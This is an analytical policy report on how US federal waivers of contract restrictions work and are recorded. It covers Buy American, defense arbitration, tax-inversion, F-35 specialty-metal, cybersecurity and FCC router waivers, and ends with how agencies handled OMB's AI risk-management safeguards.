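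The US Trade Representative, using power delegated by the president, waives Buy American rules for about 60 countries covered by trade agreements. The waiver applies only to contracts above a minimum value, which in 2018 ranged from $25,000 for Canada to $180,000 for most members of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. It does not cover weapons or contracts reserved for small businesses. The contracting officer decides whether an agreement applies, again without higher review.

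A trade waiver replaces the Buy American preference with another restriction. When the World Trade Organization agreement covers a purchase, the agency may normally buy only products from the United States or an approved country. A Chinese product that could compete at a price disadvantage under the Buy American Act is then excluded, unless the agency gets too few acceptable offers. The agreements remove some protection for American manufacturers but still exclude many foreign suppliers.

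Jean Heilman Grier, a trade lawyer, argued on the Djaghe blog that trade agreements do not undermine the Act, citing the $550 million in purchases made under them. The figure suggests that the agreements' direct effect is small, but it understates the role of trading partners, because all but two of the 27 defense partners also have trade agreements with the United States. Without the defense exception, some of the $2.9 billion in defense purchases might have qualified under those agreements.

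Trade agreements open far more purchasing to foreign bidders than those bidders win. *Trump Signs Memo on Canadian Goods in Federal Procurement* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a September 2026 presidential memorandum put the purchasing covered by the World Trade Organization agreement at more than $280 billion a year. The memorandum told officials to identify Canadian products that they could legally remove from civilian purchasing. Removing these products would narrow a standing exemption for political reasons, without changing any rule on individual waivers.

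Commercial information technology is the simplest case, because the Act's restriction does not apply to it and the FAR requires no finding. Recorded spending under this exception is at most the $700 million in the table's third row, which seems surprisingly little for a government that buys so many computers. This may be partly because many of those computers count as American under the rule for off-the-shelf products or fall under a trade agreement.

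This exception matters more for AI than its recorded cost suggests, because agencies usually buy AI systems as commercial software or services. An AI safety condition with a similar exception would therefore cover very little. Agencies would rarely need waivers, so the record would suggest near-perfect compliance even though most purchases were exempt.

### What the 745 posted waivers include

The public website that GAO studied in 2023 lists waiver decisions rather than dollar amounts. Of the 745 waivers GAO counted, 662 were for the government's own purchases and 83 were for infrastructure projects funded through federal grants and loans. Of the purchasing waivers, 638 were for nonavailability and 24 were for urgent needs. More than half of all waivers were for laboratory equipment and supplies. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 30 percent of the total, more than any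 other agency.

Agencies had posted no public-interest waivers for purchasing, yet the Defense Department bought $2.9 billion of goods from allies on public-interest grounds in 2017. The department made its public-interest decisions years ago, for whole countries, so an officer who relies on one makes no new decision to post.

Suppose a research agency buys a German microscope for $50,000 under a nonavailability waiver, and the Air Force buys $50 million of British engine parts. The website would add one waiver, for the microscope, while the contract database would add $50.05 million in foreign purchases. Both records would be correct, but anyone who judged the Act by the website would miss 99.9 percent of the foreign spending.

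The two records also cover different programs. The website includes waivers for grants, which the contract database's figures leave out, and the database includes goods for use abroad, which the Act never covered. Dividing the $700 million by the 745 waivers therefore doesn't give an average value per waiver.

The website's categories are also unreliable. Defense Logistics Agency officials told GAO that they used waivers to buy foreign shipping containers because American ones cost too much. The website could not yet record cost-based purchases, so the container waivers the agency posted must be under another heading, presumably nonavailability.

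GSA had built the missing form by 2023 and was waiting for OMB to review it. GAO asked OMB to set a date. OMB replied in July 2024 that it was working with GSA on the problem, but by September 2025, according to GAO, it planned no further action on this recommendation or on three others, which concerned correcting errors, publishing the results of agency audits and measuring whether the website works. GSA said in January 2026 that it and OMB had paused drafting an agreement on the website's future while the administration discussed changes to the program.

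GAO's figure from June 2023 also seems to be the latest published count. The government's portal, *Made in America Waivers Data*, describes waivers as rare and offers complete lists for download, but it doesn't show a total. Someone could get a current count from those files by removing duplicates and unapproved proposals, but that count would still leave out the cost-based waivers and the standing exemptions.

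### Did central review change anything?

Until 2021, agencies largely decided on waivers themselves. An executive order in January of that year created the Made in America Office within OMB, and agencies now generally have to send the office a proposed waiver before granting it. The office returns a proposal to the agency head if it finds the proposal inconsistent with law or policy. If they disagree, they can use the White House process for resolving disputes over regulations. OMB's *Guidance Memo Improving the Transparency of Made in America Waivers* (2021) refers to an earlier instruction that agencies describe the market research and outreach behind each claim of nonavailability.

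Later in 2021, Congress required agencies to post proposed purchasing waivers for at least 15 days of public comment, except in an emergency, and barred them from granting any waiver they have not posted. A manufacturer that sees the notice can then say that it makes the product.

Posting waiver notices is sensible, because the companies that sell an American product are the most likely to know it exists. But the notices were hard to use. One industry representative searched the website for ball bearings and got several unrelated waivers. A textile mill complained that it needed more detail about a fabric to tell whether it could make it. The Defense Logistics Agency used strings of letters and numbers as titles for its container waivers. The website could not alert companies to new postings, so a manufacturer had to keep checking or risk missing the 15-day window. Another representative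 had commented on waivers and received no reply.

About 7,100 people visited the waiver page between November 2022 and May 2023, and they stayed for two minutes on average. OMB could not tell how many came from industry and how many from the agencies.

There is little evidence on whether the review or the comment period reduced waivers. GAO did not report how many proposals the office had returned or how many comments had led an agency to an American supplier. The 745 waivers were all posted after the new system began, and there is no comparable earlier count to measure them against. OMB told GAO that it had asked agencies to collect success stories, which might show that the process can work but not how often it does.

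The office may still have had an effect that can't be counted. An official who has to document market research and defend it to the White House may look harder for an American product, or decide not to request a waiver. With 12 staff in 2023, nine of them on loan from other agencies, the office had to handle roughly 40 new postings a month. That seems manageable, but a small central office may lack the expertise to check a technical claim about laboratory equipment.

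The clearest failure involved the 15 Defense Logistics Agency waivers missing from GAO's count. The agency told OMB about them, but OMB does not accept nonavailability waivers after an award, so they were not posted on the website. OMB argued that reviewing a waiver already in effect has little value. That is true for the purchase itself, but the policy keeps purchases that bypassed review out of the public record. The Defense Logistics Agency responded by reminding its contracting officers of the rule.

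Central review has survived the rewriting of the FAR. The Office of Personnel Management adopted the new Part 25 through a deviation that lists central review and public posting of nonavailability waivers among the main changes. A process that began with an executive order is therefore now part of the purchasing rules. OPM's summary mentions only nonavailability, which again leaves cost-based waivers less visible.

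Political pressure for fewer waivers has grown in 2026. In May, President Trump demanded an end to "handing out waivers like candy" (Hoodline, 2026), and Newsweek (2026) expected agencies to face closer scrutiny of large or highly visible contracts. In July, he ordered tougher terms for defense contractors that want to buy materials from China and other prohibited suppliers. They will have to prove that they looked for alternatives and present a plan for moving away from the supplier (Renshaw, 2026, *Trump orders tightening of defense supply chain waiver rules*). It is too early to see an effect, and one will be hard to detect later because no total is regularly published.

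### General waivers in infrastructure grants

Similar rules, known as Buy America, apply when states, cities and other recipients build infrastructure with federal money. The grounds for a waiver are much the same, but the cost test is whether American materials would raise the total cost of the project by more than 25 percent.

OMB wants these waivers to cover single projects where possible, but it lets agencies issue a small number of general ones in the public interest, such as exemptions for small grants or minor components, according to the National Academies' *Buy America Requirements for Federally Obligated Airports* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency's list of approved waivers includes one for Indian tribes and one for Pacific island territories, both running from January 2025 to January 2030. Each is a single entry on the list, as is a waiver for jet pumps at one Pennsylvania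 water authority.

The longest-running example is the Federal Highway Administration's 1983 waiver of its Buy America requirement for most manufactured products, which stayed in force for four decades. Under the waiver, a state could buy foreign traffic signals with federal money without further permission. In January 2025 the agency adopted a rule to end the waiver in stages, starting with a requirement for final assembly in the United States on projects funded from October 2025. A count of waivers would include this as a single waiver, although it exempted an entire class of products.

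General waivers can make sense where administering the rule would cost more than the rule is worth, as with a small grant to a remote island. The highway waiver shows the risk of granting one without an end date. Nobody had to justify it again for each project, and manufacturers had little reason to build American factories when projects could already use foreign goods.

The grant rules also show how an exception can keep a purchase out of the waiver records. The Department of the Interior's *Approved Buy America Requests* lists a nonavailability waiver, approved in June 2026, for servers, storage, networking equipment and other items to modernize the control system of the Columbia Basin Project, a large irrigation scheme in Washington State. An agency that bought ordinary commercial servers for itself could have used the exception for information technology, and no waiver would have been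 recorded.

### When a competitor can overturn a waiver

A company that loses a contract because a rival received a waiver can challenge the award. Unico Mechanical, a small business in California, twice brought such a challenge over a $4 million contract for work at the Cougar Dam power plant in Oregon.

The Army Corps of Engineers wanted new shut-off valves for the plant's turbines, and the contract required American construction materials. Before offers were due, at least one bidder asked for a waiver for two butterfly valves, according to *Bid Protests*, a note on the case by the law firm Kelley Drye. The Corps chose McMillen LLC, whose bid relied on foreign materials for the valves. Shortly after the award, the Corps added the valves and their power unit to the contract's list of exempt materials, as GAO later recounted.

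Unico protested to GAO, which dismissed the protest in November 2022 after the Corps promised to evaluate the bids again. In March 2023, GAO recommended in *Unico Mechanical Corporation—Costs* that the Corps pay Unico's costs for the part of the protest about the waiver. According to Kelley Drye, GAO found this part clearly meritorious because the Corps had not documented its waiver.

Unico also won its second challenge. The waiver was now based on a claim of unreasonable cost, but GAO found in its August 1 decision, *Unico Mechanical Corporation* (2023), that the waiver request did not include a reasonable market survey. GAO told the Corps to reevaluate the bids and make a new award decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unico Wins 'Buy American' Protest of $4 Million Army Corps Award* (2023). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) called the decision a rare case of GAO upholding a challenge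 to a Buy American waiver.

GAO objected to the evidence for the waiver and did not rule out foreign valves. If a proper survey had shown that American valves cost too much, the Corps might have been able to grant the same waiver lawfully. The decision still gives agencies a reason to do the survey, since a waiver without one can lead to months of delay and a second competition.

Unico could win its protest because the rules required specific evidence, and because it wanted the contract and knew about the waiver. A company that loses to a British supplier under a defense agreement has no market survey to challenge, because the agreement doesn't require one. Purchases of commercial information technology don't require one either. Bid protests can therefore check individual waivers, which account for a small part of foreign purchasing, but they do little to check the standing exemptions, which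 account for much more of it.

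## How do waivers work under other federal contract restrictions?

The evidence that officials must put on record before waiving a federal contract restriction varies widely. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must explain in writing why no alternative would work before waiving the defense limit on arbitration agreements. An agency head needs little more than a signed finding to waive the ban on contracts with companies that moved abroad to avoid tax. If strict clauses keep waivers rare, the restrictions that require more evidence should have fewer waivers on record.

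Most of the clauses allow a national-security waiver, which by law must serve US national security interests or avoid harming them. The defense cybersecurity certification instead has a mission-need waiver, which an agency justifies by its need to carry out its work. The table's last column describes the plan a defense official outlined in 2022.

| | Arbitration limit | Tax-inversion ban | Specialty-metals rule | Cybersecurity certification |
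|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, personally | The agency head, or a lower official in the Army | The Pentagon's head of acquisition, in the known cases | The top acquisition official of a military service or defense agency |
| Legal test | Necessary to avoid harm to national security | Required in the interest of national security | Necessary for national security interests (F-35, 2022) | The needs of the contract |
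| Duration | The contract may run no longer than it must to avoid the harm | One contract | Until delivery of the last covered aircraft (F-35, 2022) | About 180 days for the winner to become certified |
| Notice | Congress and the Federal Register, 15 business days before award | Congress, with no deadline | A press release (F-35, 2022) | None described |
| Waivers found | None by May 2011, and none known since | No public count | At least six | No public count |

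### The limit on arbitration agreements

Congress passed the arbitration limit in 2009, after former employees of defense contractors brought claims that included sexual assault by contractor employees in Iraq. Their employers had required them to agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The law bars a company with a defense contract worth more than $1 million from requiring its workers to arbitrate discrimination claims or claims arising from sexual assault or harassment, and from enforcing older agreements that require it. The limit covers the company's whole workforce, including people who never work on a defense contract, so it is a company-wide condition like Part B of Section 889.

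The waiver clause is the strictest of the four. Under *222.7404 Waiver* in DFARS, the defense supplement to the FAR, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally determine that the waiver is necessary to avoid harm to national security. The contract may last no longer than necessary to avoid that harm, so an official could not use a short emergency to justify a ten-year contract. The written determination must list the alternatives considered and explain why each would fail. The department must send it to Congress and publish it at least 15 business days before the award, which gives a rival bidder or a member of Congress time to object.

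GAO's *Legislative Restrictions on Contractor Use of Mandatory Arbitration Agreements* (2011) found that the Department of Defense had received no waiver requests and granted no waivers by May 2011. Any later waiver should be in the Federal Register, and none is publicly known.

No one requested a waiver, which suggests that the strict clause had little to do with the result. Trade associations told GAO that many of their members had never used such agreements. A company that did use them could comply by removing a paragraph from its employment contracts and not enforcing the agreements it already had, without stopping a production line or finding a new supplier. One association and one law firm suggested that open court proceedings might expose national security information, but none of the defense officials GAO interviewed shared this concern.

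The restriction had a perfect waiver record in 2010, but many contractors had nothing to waive because contracting officers had left the clause out of their contracts. Among the offices that answered a department survey, only about 14 percent of 11,504 covered contracts, or roughly 1,600, included the clause. The figure is approximate, since only 20 offices responded and some may have counted contracts that the law did not cover. The Army's and Air Force's contract-writing software did not readily flag the clause as required, so officers had to know about it and add it by hand. The Air Force had updated its software by the time of GAO's report, and the department expected to fix the problem everywhere.

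The procedure may still have discouraged some requests. Industry representatives complained that they did not know what a request should contain or when the department would grant one. DFARS PGI's *Restrictions on the Use of Mandatory Arbitration Agreements* (2025), the department's procedural guidance, gives an email address and a subject line for requests but does not explain either point.

The recent rewrite of the purchasing rules kept the waiver clause almost word for word. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 22*, in effect since February 17, 2026, still requires the personal decision, the discussion of alternatives and the 15-day notice. It also exempts purchases of commercial products and services from the restriction.

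The same document contains a much looser waiver clause. Contractors on construction and service projects in Alaska, Hawaii and the US territories must hire local residents when unemployment there is above the national average. The agency head can waive this rule case by case "in the interest of national security", and the clause does not mention alternatives or notice to Congress. One department administers both rules, so comparing their waiver records would be useful, but the hiring rule does not require anyone to publish its waivers.

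### The ban on companies that moved abroad to avoid tax

An American company can lower its taxes through an "inversion", in which a new foreign parent takes over its property while most of the shareholders stay the same. Ingersoll-Rand, a manufacturer run from the United States, did this in 2001 by moving its legal address from New Jersey to Bermuda. Congress responded in 2002 by barring the new Department of Homeland Security from contracting with inverted companies. In 2007 it extended the ban across the government to contracts funded by annual appropriations.

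The original waiver clause was so broad that many large contracts could have qualified. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Contracting with Inverted Domestic Corporations*, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to waive the ban if homeland security required it, or if a waiver would prevent the loss of any American job or avoid any additional cost to the government. Congress removed the job and cost grounds in 2003 and changed "homeland security" to "national security" in 2004. In 2005 it required other agencies, under a similar ban, to report waivers to Congress, and later versions of that ban kept the requirement.

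The present clause, FAR's *9.108-4 Waiver*, lets any agency head waive the ban for a specific contract after finding in writing that national security requires it. The agency must report the finding to Congress, but the clause sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the agency to consider alternatives or publish anything. The Army's version, AFARS's *5109.108-4 Waiver*, lets an assistant secretary approve the waiver and allows the Army to delegate that power further. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new FAR texts, shows that the overhaul moved the clause to 9.108-5 but kept its legal test.

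There is no public count of these waivers. Someone with access to the reports to Congress could count them, but the total might be very low because companies found so many other ways to keep their contracts.

*Ingersoll Finds Escaping U.S. Tax No Penalty as Contracts Flow* (Mider, 2014), a Bloomberg investigation, found that more than a dozen large companies with foreign tax addresses were earning over $1 billion a year from the government. Some fell outside the ban's legal definition, which covers a company only if former shareholders of the American company own at least 80 percent of the new one, and which leaves out companies with substantial business in their new home country. Accenture, a consulting company that earned $960 million from federal contracts in 2013, argued that it had never been an American company, and GAO had reached the same conclusion in 2002.

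Ingersoll-Rand benefited from a lapse in the ban and an exemption for existing contracts. Because the ban depended on annual funding bills, it lapsed between the end of September 2008 and March 2009. In December 2008, the Energy Department signed a contract that made the company one of 16 approved bidders for energy-saving work on government buildings. When the ban returned, projects under that contract and earlier contracts stayed exempt, and the company won 10 such projects worth more than $350 million. The largest was a $124 million heating project at a naval air station in Virginia. The Navy awarded it in August 2009, while the ban was in force, under a contract that Ingersoll-Rand's subsidiary Trane had held since 1999.

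The ban on spending appropriated funds also did not cover work paid for with other money. An Ingersoll-Rand unit earned over $100 million maintaining equipment at supermarkets on military bases. A surcharge on purchases at the stores paid for this work.

Agencies often relied on what companies told them. Xoma, a drugmaker, stated in the government's contractor database that it was not inverted. Its spokeswoman later said an employee had probably checked the wrong box, but that other exceptions made its contracts lawful. Cooper Industries, a manufacturer, told investors in 2009 that it had received $8 million in contracts that the ban probably should have prevented.

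A legal opinion may have created the broadest way around the 2002 ban on contracts with inverted companies. nalert (2015), a blog that reprinted a later Bloomberg report, described a memorandum to the Department of Homeland Security in which Ingersoll-Rand argued in part that trade agreements had invalidated the ban. The department endorsed the memorandum in 2014. Under that reasoning, virtually every inverted company could compete for contracts. An agency that accepts such an argument exempts a whole class of companies without having a waiver to report.

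The ban did have some effect. McDermott International, an engineering company incorporated in Panama, cited the ban when it spun off its government business as a separate American company in 2010. Ingersoll-Rand said it had avoided some bids for several years. But a company that can use an old contract or a favorable definition has no reason to ask an agency head for a national-security finding, even if that finding is easy to make.

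A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 and printed in the Congressional Record (2026) would close several of these routes. It would lower the ownership threshold from 80 percent to just over 50 percent, cover many joint ventures and apply to new orders under old contracts. It would also let agencies waive the ban when necessary to run federal health programs efficiently. This is a mission-need test, probably easier to meet than the current one. Because contractors would have fewer other ways to avoid the ban, agencies could use this waiver far more than the current one. However, the bill covers only inversions completed since May 8, 2014, so its new definition would not cover Ingersoll-Rand's.

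### Chinese magnets in the F-35

The specialty-metals rule restricts the use of foreign high-performance magnets and metals such as titanium in American weapons, out of concern that the United States could lose access to foreign supplies during a conflict. It has had more known waivers than the arbitration limit or the inversion ban, and the best-documented ones involve the F-35 fighter.

In August 2012, Northrop Grumman found that the radar it builds for the F-35 contained Japanese magnets that broke the rule, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News (2014). Northrop told Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, which told the Pentagon. An investigation of all the aircraft's parts then found two more cases, in the radar and in Honeywell components that help position the doors and landing gear.

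Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief arms buyer, allowed both suppliers to use Chinese magnets. Without the waivers, the companies could have faced sanctions and the F-35 program could have faced further delays, according to *U.S. Waived Laws To Keep F-35 On Track With China-Made Parts*, a Reuters story in Amwal Al Ghad. A Pentagon spokeswoman said Kendall had issued five such waivers since the rule began to cover high-performance magnets in 2009, according to another Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. *Scourge of the Red Magnets*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that the department granted similar waivers for the B-1B bomber, F-16s for export and a missile interceptor.

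The spokeswoman said the Pentagon had concluded that the materials posed no risk. They plausibly posed no risk to the safety of the aircraft, since a magnet of the right quality works the same wherever its metal comes from. But a harmless part can still leave the military dependent on a Chinese supplier, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

Another banned magnet was found ten years later. On August 19, 2022, the agency that oversees defense contracts told the F-35 program office that a Honeywell pump contained a Chinese cobalt-samarium alloy, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon stopped accepting new aircraft on August 31. The alloy was in all of the more than 825 F-35s delivered by then, including those for foreign customers, according to The War Zone's *Chinese Alloy Is In Every F-35, Pentagon Seeks Waiver To Continue Deliveries*. The aircraft had used the magnet since 2003,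 according to a Bloomberg report in AviationPros' *F-35 Deliveries To Resume After Chinese Alloy Prompted Halt* (2022). The earlier investigation of all the parts therefore apparently missed it.

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, signed a national-security waiver on October 8, a little over five weeks after deliveries stopped. The Aviationist's *Pentagon Approves Waiver To Resume F-35 Deliveries After Halt Over Chinese Alloy* (2022) quotes his statement, which named the part and limited the waiver to 126 aircraft awaiting delivery or still to come under one production contract. The waiver would end when the Pentagon accepted the last of these aircraft, which it expected to do by October 31, 2023.

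Honeywell found another source for the alloy. Lockheed Martin could install compliant parts as early as November 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Pentagon Waiver, Deliveries Resume of New F-35s With Chinese Magnets*, so some of the 126 aircraft may not have needed the waiver. A fix within about three months of the discovery suggests that stopping deliveries put pressure on the suppliers. It also raises the question of why nobody made the change earlier, though perhaps nobody with the power to order it knew about the alloy.

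This is one of the better documented waivers in the public record, because it gives the number of aircraft, a reason and an expected end date. But it covered at most 13 percent of the F-35s that had the alloy or might receive it (126 of more than 951). The Pentagon had accepted the rest without anyone having to decide whether to waive the rule. Officials can only waive a breach they know about, so waiver records are little help in assessing a restriction that nobody checks.

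Northrop's own report started the investigation, and companies may be more willing to report a banned part if they can expect a waiver like those granted in 2012. But suppliers may also check their parts less carefully if they expect forgiveness every time. The F-35 record is not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

The rule also exempts some metal in off-the-shelf commercial items. The Department of Defense's procedures require an annual internal report on these purchases that gives the contract number, dollar value and item, so this exception leaves a fuller record than most.

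The ban on foreign specialty metals is set by statute, so the overhaul cannot lift it. The defense supplement has been changing in the same two stages as the FAR since February 2026, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*.

### The cybersecurity certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program requires defense contractors to prove that they protect the Defense Department's sensitive information. The first version did not allow waivers. *Pentagon waivers for CMMC requirements to be determined based on DOD contract* (Friedman, 2022) described plans to introduce them in the second version.

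Under those plans, a program manager who thought a purchase could not wait for a certified supplier would ask the top acquisition official of the military service or defense agency for a waiver before inviting bids. Companies would have no part in the request. If the official agreed, a company could win the contract without the certificate but would then have to get one, probably within 180 days. Stacy Bostjanick, a Defense Department official who directed the program, also expected the department and the contractor to have a plan to protect the data in the meantime.

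Under this design, the waiver only postpones certification. On a five-year contract, a winner that meets the 180-day deadline is uncertified for about a tenth of the time, whereas a waiver of the inversion ban can last for the whole contract. But this depends on the department enforcing the deadline, and it may find it hard to dismiss a contractor over a missing certificate once the company is doing urgent work.

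Having the official decide before the bids arrive also limits favoritism, but it makes the waiver harder to challenge. In the dispute over dam valves in Oregon, Unico could complain that the Army Corps had waived a requirement for its rival. When an agency waives a requirement for every bidder, no bidder is treated worse than another. A certified company that has already paid for its security might still resent competing against companies that have not.

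Robert Metzger, a contracting lawyer whom Friedman quoted, expected few waivers. The department thought 80,000 companies would need the middle level of certification, and Metzger argued that it could process requests from only a tiny fraction of them. Waivers for whole contracts would require fewer decisions than waivers for companies, but the department's time would still be limited.

No public count exists to test his prediction. The plans came before the final rule, so some details may have changed. According to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, the department reorganized its cybersecurity clauses through deviations that took effect in February 2026. Anyone who counts waivers across that date will have to match the old clauses to the new ones.

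### Newer bans on Chinese suppliers

Congress has continued to add bans aimed at Chinese suppliers, and they are too new to have a useful waiver record.

| Ban | What the waiver clause allows | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products with chips from certain Chinese makers (defense act for fiscal year 2023) | An agency head can grant up to two years at a time, and renew | Congress set the start for December 2027 |
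| Defense contracts with listed Chinese military companies (defense act for fiscal year 2024) | The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban | Congress set the start for June 30, 2026, with a wider ban on their goods a year later |
| Certain biotechnology suppliers (BIOSECURE Act) | Up to 365 days, then one extension of up to 180 days | Law since December 2025, but the ban applies only after a change to the FAR |

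The biotechnology ban has the tightest time limit. Under *41 U.S.C. Chapter 37*, an ordinary waiver can last at most 545 days, including any extension, although the law has a separate clause for health care overseas. An agency that wants an extension needs OMB's approval and must justify it to Congress within 10 days of granting it. By contrast, the DNI could extend the Defense Department's seven-week Section 889 waiver by two years. A hard limit works well if agencies can find another supplier in 18 months. Otherwise, they will probably look for an exception or ask Congress to change the law.

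The purchasing rules for such bans are still changing. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), revised in July, directs contracting officers to use the new FAR text on supply-chain security along with a rewritten defense supplement.

### The FCC's waivers for foreign routers

Outside federal purchasing, equipment bans by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) show how quickly a broad ban can need a broad waiver. The FCC, which approves electronic devices for sale in the United States, added foreign-made drones to its list of banned equipment in December 2025. In March 2026 it added foreign-made home routers, except those that security officials clear individually.

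The ban was meant for new models, but it also affected devices people already owned. Under a rule change from late 2025, manufacturers could no longer modify listed equipment, even to fix a security flaw in its software. Without a waiver, owners would have kept using routers that nobody could legally patch. The FCC waived this restriction for drones in January, and for routers the same day it banned them.

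In May, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended both waivers until at least January 1, 2029, and widened them to cover larger software changes. The office also plans to recommend that the commissioners consider making them permanent. In June the FCC granted another waiver under the router ban, and it continued to receive requests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026).

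The legal test was looser than the defense clauses' tests. The office, acting under delegated power, had only to find that special circumstances justified the waiver and that it served the public interest. Yet the update waivers made the public safer, and the FCC published its reasons. The waivers corrected a mistake in the rule, which should have exempted security updates from the beginning, so anyone who judged the rule by its number of waivers would wrongly count them as evidence of weakness.

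### Do strict clauses mean fewer waivers?

Looser waiver clauses do not consistently have more known waivers. The arbitration limit has the strictest clause and no known waivers, but the clause for DNI waivers from Section 889 is much looser and only a handful of those waivers are known. Buy American nonavailability waivers usually require far more work, yet agencies have posted hundreds.

The consequences of refusing a waiver explain the pattern better. If the Secretary of Defense had refused an arbitration waiver, the company could have changed its employment contracts. If LaPlante had refused the F-35 waiver, finished fighters would have stayed on the ground until Honeywell replaced the magnets. A laboratory that needs an instrument no American company makes is in a similar position. Under the inversion ban, companies could usually keep their contracts without a waiver, so officials seldom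 had to decide whether to refuse one.

Strictness may still matter, because its effect is hard to separate from those of the other causes. Congress can more easily adopt a strict waiver clause when it expects few companies to need a waiver. A demanding procedure can also deter companies from applying, which leaves no record, and neither the arbitration rule nor the inversion ban requires agencies to publish the requests they refuse. Publicity also distorts the comparison. The public learned about Kendall's waivers because Reuters obtained Pentagon documents, and similar waivers in less famous programs could have gone unnoticed.

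A better test would be a restriction whose waiver clause changed while the rest stayed the same. The inversion ban came close in 2003, when Congress removed jobs and cost as grounds for a waiver, but there are no published counts of waivers from before or after. The Department of Homeland Security's first big contract in 2004, worth up to $10 billion, went to Accenture, which had incorporated in Bermuda in 2001. The ban then covered only companies that had moved after November 2002, so the department did not need a waiver.

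## How have civilian agencies used waivers from existing AI risk rules?

Civilian agencies can waive their own AI safety duties but have hardly ever done so. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a news survey of 28 agencies after the main deadline in April 2026, described only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. By then, agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI. They more often relabeled a risky system, withdrew it or left a requirement unmet.

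### What agencies must do

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

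Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, ensure that humans can intervene, let affected people appeal, and collect feedback. Some of these duties are conditional. For example, an agency must provide a fail-safe only "when practicable" and appeals only "when appropriate".

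Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the safeguards. They must stop using any high-impact AI that lacks them, unless it is a small, short pilot that the agency's chief AI officer has certified.

The chief AI officer can also waive one or more safeguards for a specific system. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its setting and find in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground makes this partly a mission-need waiver. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must confirm every waiver annually and must report each one to OMB within 30 days.

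The waivers should also be easy to find. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to post a summary and justification of each waiver by April 3, 2026. An agency that keeps a system out of its public inventory must still publish how many requirements it has waived for that system. The DNI's Section 889 waivers have no comparable publication rule. But the AI waiver has no final end date and needs no phase-out plan, and the official who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

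### Relabelling became easier than a waiver

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The test for a waiver stayed the same, but the other ways agencies could be excused from the duties changed.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
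| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year from OMB, with no renewal | None |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited and certified |
| Who can decide that a presumed use is not risky | Only the chief AI officer | "An appropriate agency official" |
| What the decision requires | A documented risk assessment | Written notice to the chief AI officer |
| Report of the decision to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |

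Under the 2024 memo, relabelling a system took about as much work as waiving a safeguard. Both required a risk assessment and a decision by the chief AI officer, and agencies had to report both to OMB within a month. Under the 2025 memo, a less senior official can relabel a system by explaining the decision in writing. Relabelling removes every safeguard, while a waiver removes only the ones it covers.

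Two checks on relabelling remain. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of it. The memo is not entirely consistent, because a table at the end includes relabelling decisions in what agencies must report directly to OMB.

### The extensions of 2024

Agencies made heavy use of the extensions in the first memo, which were in substance temporary waivers. Each extension suspended the duties for one named system for up to a year. To get one, an agency had to explain why it could not comply, how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, and how it would reach full compliance.

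OMB granted extensions for 206 (91 percent) of the 227 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety by December 16, 2024, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had flagged 145 uses, according to Burgan's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Only 21 flagged uses government-wide had no extension, so at least 124 of the VA's must have had one.

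The final share of flagged uses with extensions may have been lower. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the policy institute Brookings, counted 351 flagged uses in the final 2024 inventory. If OMB granted no more extensions after mid-December, 59 percent of those uses had one. Even at that share, most flagged uses did not meet the rules on time.

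Agencies most often asked for more time to conduct independent evaluations, reduce newly discovered risks and complete impact assessments. In reviewing these requests, OMB considered whether a refusal would force an agency to switch off AI that supported critical services. The F-35 waivers involved similar pressure.

OMB had said it would not renew any extension, but it never had to enforce that limit because M-25-21 set the new deadline four months after the longest extension would have run out. In effect, every agency received 16 months beyond the original deadline, whether or not it had asked for more time or written a plan.

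### What happened in April 2026

As of late 2025, 17 of the 20 compliance plans in FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* addressed a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. Four agencies, including the VA and the Department of Labor, reported that they had found no system that needed one.

The April survey then found several other responses to the deadline:

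| Agency | What it did or reported | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, Los Alamos | Waived independent review of a document search tool | Waiver |
| Energy, Oak Ridge | Changed two Microsoft Copilot tools to "not high-impact" | Reclassification |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Changed a records management system to "not high-impact"; another system had not met every requirement | Reclassification; unmet duties |
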